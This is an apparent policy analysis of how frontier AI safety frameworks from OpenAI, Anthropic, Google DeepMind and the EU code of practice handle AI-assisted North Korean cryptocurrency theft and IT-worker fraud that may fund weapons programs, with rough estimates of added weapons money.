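OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On the same day, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it. OpenAI based that conclusion on Astra's ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person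 guiding each step. The definition of the threshold did not cover what an attacker might do with the proceeds.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's response to a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets a far lower bar for harm, covering a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in losses, in a single incident.

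The weapons category in this document covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI defines it as the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making it easier to design, develop or acquire the weapons or related materials. Buying parts with stolen money could count as acquiring them. But OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by how much scientific and technical help they give, and both upper tiers are about biological and chemical weapons. A model that was very good at raising money for weapons could therefore still be in the lowest tier.

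The document mentions theft only in its loss-of-control category, where it means theft by a model that no person is directing. Theft by a person using a model belongs under hacking, if anywhere.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is narrower still. It covers only the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. One is for models that help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known weapon, and the other is for models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19. The remaining two concern AI systems that sabotage their users and AI that automates research. The policy has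 no threshold for hacking, fraud or nuclear weapons.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the CBRN development of "moderately resourced state programs". That phrase describes North Korea fairly well, but the threshold was about help with development, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would have counted money as help. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current list of thresholds has no equivalent. Weapons development now appears only as an example of a field in which automated research could upset the balance of power, and for now Anthropic tests only for automation of AI research.

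Anthropic covers hacking in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet the California law. The framework sorts models into tiers for cyber offense, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for government rules listed hacking among four catastrophic risks, but described it as large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The hackers who robbed Binance used a fake job interview and an employee's stolen access, so even a perfect measure of vulnerability discovery would miss much of what they did.

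Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) lists CBRN weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation as its misuse risks, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, so fraud has no category of its own there either. According to the framework's previous version, from September 2025, the company sets thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then working out the minimum abilities a model needs to follow them. That method leaves more room for weapons funding than OpenAI's does. If Google DeepMind judged that a North Korean theft was one of the main paths to a nuclear disaster, it could set a threshold for the abilities the thieves need. It would have to justify that judgment when there are much shorter paths to severe harm, such as a model that explains how to make a pathogen.

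Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation, according to *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a comparison of companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI dangers. They must also look for others. METR (2025), in a template for a company policy under the code, defines the relevant risks as large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Money for a nuclear arsenal is a matter of public security, so a developer could add it. But developers set their own measurable limits for each risk under the code, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), and a company has little reason to add a risk that is so hard to measure.

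| Policy | Weapons | Hacking | Fraud | Harm it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, with nuclear under research | Yes | No category | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | All four CBRN types, but detailed tiers only for biological and chemical | Yes | No category | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
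| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological | In a separate policy | No category | Existential threats and similar |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN | Yes | No category | Severe harm |
| EU code of practice | CBRN | Yes | Not among the four required risks | Large-scale harm to the public |

### The criterion that decides it

OpenAI gives the clearest reasons for what it tracks. A danger must meet five criteria, and the main obstacle to including weapons funding is the "net new" criterion. It requires that the harm was not already possible with the tools of about 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

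North Korea was already testing nuclear weapons and stealing cryptocurrency well before 2021, so a state that pays for part of its arsenal with stolen cryptocurrency is not net new. But the words "at that scale" mean that a large enough increase in theft could count. If AI models enabled North Korea to steal $10 billion every year, that would be an outcome it could not have reached before. Most of the 2026 total came from a single theft, so it is weak evidence that such a change has begun.

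Weapons funding may also fail two of OpenAI's other criteria. The ability must be measurable, and no test of a model can show how Kim Jong Un will spend his money. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Parts bought with stolen money may take years to become a missile, and in that time governments can freeze coins and seize shipments. A finished warhead is much harder to undo, as two decades of failed diplomacy have shown, so one could argue that the harm is then impossible to remedy.

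OpenAI uses these criteria to decide whether an ability deserves its own category. Weapons funding would not qualify, but OpenAI could still mention weapons money in its reasoning about hacking, which already has a category.

### One theft, scored several ways

Suppose that the Bybit hackers had used a model for everything: the fake recruiter's messages, the changes to the website's code and the plan for moving the coins. (There is no evidence that they did.)

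A test for hacking would probably register the website code, and perhaps the steps through the supplier's cloud account, but it would give little weight to the recruiter, although he got the hackers in. The $1.46 billion loss would exceed the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework counts damage as severe when it reaches "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Even if that means only $200 billion, the theft would amount to less than 1% of it. A test for weapons would register nothing, because nobody asked the model about weapons.

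The theft would count as a financial loss to a Dubai exchange. The score would be the same whether North Korea spent half the proceeds on solid-fuel missiles or a criminal gang spent them on cars.

The policy would not count smaller operations at all. Bybit and Binance are the only North Korean thefts that have passed $1 billion. Because the policy counts losses incident by incident, it leaves out the combined amount that one government received from all the others. IT workers are even less likely to reach the threshold, because their income comes in thousands of separate paychecks, and a worker who does the job properly may cause the employer no obvious damage.

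Missiles account for perhaps half of the programs' rough yearly cost, but they are delivery systems, so they aren't clearly part of CBRN. Even a developer who agreed to count weapons funding under CBRN might therefore count only half of it.

### How much weapons money a model might add

The effect of a model on weapons funding is the product of three numbers:

**added weapons money = added theft × part kept after laundering × part that reaches the programs**

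Added theft is the amount the hackers steal in a year beyond what they would have stolen with their other tools. The part that reaches the weapons programs does not include money that only replaces other funding.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added theft per year | $20 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Part kept | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Part that reaches the programs | 10% | 30% | 75% |
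| **Added weapons money per year** | **$0.7 million** | **$18 million** | **$338 million** |

All of these inputs are guesses. The amounts for added theft are 1%, 5% and 25% of the roughly $2 billion that North Korea stole in 2025. The 35% figure for the share the thieves keep is about what they might keep of the Binance money after the freezes, and the 90% figure assumes no freezes and a cheap broker. The shares that reach the weapons programs are judgments about Kim's priorities.

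At South Korean analysts' prices, $18 million buys three or four short-range missiles, or a little over 1% of what the programs may cost in a year. The high value would pay for eleven intercontinental missiles and raise the budget by a fifth or more. The low value would not pay for a single missile of any kind. A range this wide can't tell a developer whether to worry, but it does show which number to investigate. Here is the result when one number changes and the other two stay at their middle values:

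| Number that changes | Lowest result | Highest result | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added theft | $3.6 million | $90 million | 25 |
| Part that reaches the programs | $6 million | $45 million | 7.5 |
| Part kept after laundering | $10.5 million | $27 million | 2.6 |

The effect of AI on theft is the largest unknown, and laundering matters least, even though tracing companies have studied it the most. This ranking depends on the ranges used. ICAN's percentages imply that the programs' share is 2%, which is probably much too low. Using that figure would reduce the result to $1.2 million and make the programs' share the largest unknown.

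The $18 million is also an average, and the amount in any single year would be very different. An extra $100 million stolen a year could come from a one-in-fifteen annual chance of another theft the size of Bybit's. The programs would then get nothing extra in fourteen years out of fifteen and about $263 million in the other.

The effect is smaller still for a single company, because North Korean operators can switch to other models. A company that blocked them would deny them only the extra benefit its model gives over the next best one. If the next best model gave the hackers four-fifths of the benefit, the middle estimate would fall from $18 million to $3.6 million. This argument is fair for a company with an ordinary model but weaker for one whose model is far ahead in hacking, and if every company relied on it, none would block the hackers.

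The calculation for the IT workers is slightly different because they earn wages. If AI raised their pay by $48 million a year, as in the earlier example, the state took between 55% and 90% of the increase, and 30% of the state's share reached the weapons programs, the programs would receive between $8 million and $13 million. That is around half the middle estimate for theft, and none of the policies tracks the IT work.

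### From tests to dollars, and from dollars to harm

Researchers have begun to quantify AI-enabled cyber harm, but their estimates don't cover weapons funding. One of the two smart contract tests gave a result in dollars, which can be used directly in a formula. The other, EVMbench, gave success rates, which are better for comparing models. Neither result is a forecast of what anyone would earn in a year.

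To forecast added theft, a developer would need to estimate how many attempts the hackers make, how often they succeed, and how much they get each time. Suppose North Korean groups make 1,000 serious attempts a year, 4% succeed, and the average haul is $25 million. They would steal $1 billion, about what they took in the first ten months of 2026 outside Binance. If a model let them make 10% more attempts and raised the success rate from 4% to 4.4%, they would steal $1.21 billion, an increase of $210 million, even though each improvement would be hard to notice.

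Tests like EVMbench can help estimate the success rate, at least for the technical steps. Companies that hackers target can help estimate the number of attempts by reporting them. Binance, for example, reported stopping 57 in 2026. The average haul is the hardest of the three to estimate, because one theft from an exchange like Binance would bring in more than a hundred ordinary thefts.

The policies measure harm in deaths and damage, so scoring weapons funding requires a judgment about how much harm each dollar in North Korea's weapons budget does, as well as a forecast of the money. In the middle case, victims lose $100 million and the programs gain $18 million, so the weapons effect would equal the theft itself if each weapons dollar caused about $5.60 of expected harm. If a nuclear war cost $1 trillion, a round and perhaps low figure, the extra $18 million would have to raise the chance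 of such a war that year by 0.01 percentage points to do that much harm.

Reasonable people could put the harm per dollar at nearly zero or at well above $5.60, and there is no experiment to settle the question. North Korea already has dozens of warheads, and the next one probably changes the danger much less than the first few did. A 1% change in Kim's budget may hardly affect his behavior or his neighbors'. But more missiles and tests create more chances for an accident or a misreading, and a larger arsenal could make Kim more willing to take risks or sell technology.

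If a model doubles what the hackers steal, it doubles both the victims' losses and the weapons money, so the ratio between them stays the same. How much AI helps the hackers therefore matters for deciding how dangerous a model is, but hardly at all for deciding whether a score that leaves out weapons is badly wrong. That depends on Kim's spending and the harm per dollar, which are questions for specialists on North Korea because an AI company's test team can't answer them.

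### Counting the money in cyber and fraud scores

The argument for counting weapons funding in hacking and fraud scores is that scores should reflect consequences. If two models could each help steal $1 billion, but one is more useful to a state that would spend the money on missiles, scoring them as equally dangerous leaves out the worst part of the harm. Counting weapons funding would also force developers to create a fraud category. They could test how many more remote jobs a person with poor English and weak programming skills could hold with a model's help than with older tools. The results would be useful even if none of the money went to weapons.

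A capability score describes a model, but where the stolen money goes depends on the user. The same model could help a ransomware gang in one country and a state intelligence agency in another. A tester could multiply the theft losses by an average "weapons factor", but that factor would be an estimate of who commits cybercrime, and it would change with North Korea's share of the thefts each year. On Chainalysis's figures for that share, a model released in 2021 would be rated about six times as dangerous by 2026, even if nobody had altered it.

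Raising the score might also have no effect. Astra has already reached OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, so counting weapons funding could not move it to a higher one. The developer would still have to decide which uses the safeguards must cover. A filter that blocks exploit code will not stop anyone from using the model to write a fake recruiter's messages or split stolen coins into thousands of transfers, and the link to weapons funding gives the developer some reason to guard against those uses too.

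### Leaving it out

The opposite view is that weapons thresholds should measure only help with weapons, because their main virtue is that they are narrow. Anthropic's protections for chemical and biological weapons rely on classifiers, programs that check conversations for dangerous content and block it. They can do this because very few people have an innocent reason to ask how to spread a nerve agent. If help with raising money also counted, every good programming model would cross the weapons threshold. The developer would then have to apply strict protections to ordinary office work or, more likely, stop taking the threshold seriously.

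This seems right for the weapons threshold, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore the money everywhere else. The policies already leave out fraud, so if developers also leave the funding effect out of their reasoning about hacking, no part of their formal risk assessment covers the IT worker scheme. Their investigators would still ban North Korean accounts under the rules against fraud, as they do now, but nobody would be responsible for estimating the size of the problem or checking whether a new model had made it worse.

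### Using it in threat models of particular states

A developer could also leave the funding effect out of the scores and include it in its threat model for a named state. This fits how developers already work, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both start from scenarios, and the EU's code requires signatories to write scenarios for each risk they identify. Anthropic has to explain in its regular risk reports which threat models it assesses and why.

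A scenario for North Korea might give a range for each of the three numbers above, separately for theft and wages. The developer would then identify the steps where its model helped most and decide what to watch. It might find that interview coaching added more weapons money than help with exploit code, and assign more investigators to fake job applicants. When Treasury or MSMT published new evidence on how North Korea spends the money, the developer could update the scenario without changing any model's score.

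This has drawbacks. Developers lack the intelligence that governments have, so they would repeat estimates like the 50% and 40% without being able to check them. The choice of states could also look political, because American companies would presumably write scenarios about North Korea and Iran but not about an American ally that also hides its weapons spending. And developers could easily ignore a scenario's results unless they decided in advance which results would trigger a safeguard.

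Whether stolen cryptocurrency funds missiles depends on who stole it, and the threat model is the only part of these policies that describes the user. The funding effect therefore fits better in a threat model than in a score. A threat model could also cover help with buying weapons parts. OpenAI's definition of CBRN risk already mentions acquisition, so a developer could count such help as weapons assistance without a theory of how theft affects weapons budgets.

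### Objections

If a score of an AI model's general abilities counts weapons funding, there is no stopping point. North Korea also earns foreign currency from coal, seafood, animation and artillery shells, so a model that helps a Chinese fish importer write invoices adds a little to the same treasury. The Security Council accepted this reasoning in full when it banned North Korean textile exports, but it was acting against one country, not classifying weaving as a weapons skill. A threat model of North Korea avoids the problem because analysts can start with the country's largest sources of income and stop when the sums become trivial.

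Counting a theft as both a financial loss and weapons funding does not count the same harm twice, because the harms fall on different people. Bybit lost the coins, and people within range of the missiles face the added danger. Double counting would be a problem if a developer added the scores for hacking and weapons into one total, because a single ability would then raise both scores. The policies instead apply the thresholds separately, so a model that crosses either one needs the safeguards for that threshold, whatever it scores on the other.

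The objection that North Korea is already capable has more force, because a model lets the country do more of what it can already do. OpenAI's net new criterion makes this objection part of its policy. The criterion makes sense for terrorists, most of whom can't make a biological weapon at all, so the danger jumps when a model removes the obstacle. With a state program the danger grows gradually, and a rule designed to catch jumps will miss it. Anthropic's old threshold for state programs shows that at least one developer has thought gradual help to a state could matter enough to need a separate threshold. By the figures above, though, one model's contribution to North Korea's funding would have to be near the top of the range to be comparable with the help Anthropic seems to have had in mind.

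Other remedies may also work better than anything an AI developer can do. The emergency stop that Binance lacked might have saved as much money as AI would, at the middle estimate, add to North Korean theft in several decades. Chinese banks and brokers could make the stolen coins much harder to spend if Beijing acted on the names it has received.

OpenAI used a similar argument when it stopped tracking persuasion, saying that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. But a model does the same amount of harm wherever the best remedy lies. A developer can't make Binance rehearse an emergency stop, but it can look for fake job applicants among its own users. That is a small burden compared with holding back a model, and it would be worth doing even if the added weapons money were close to the bottom of the range.
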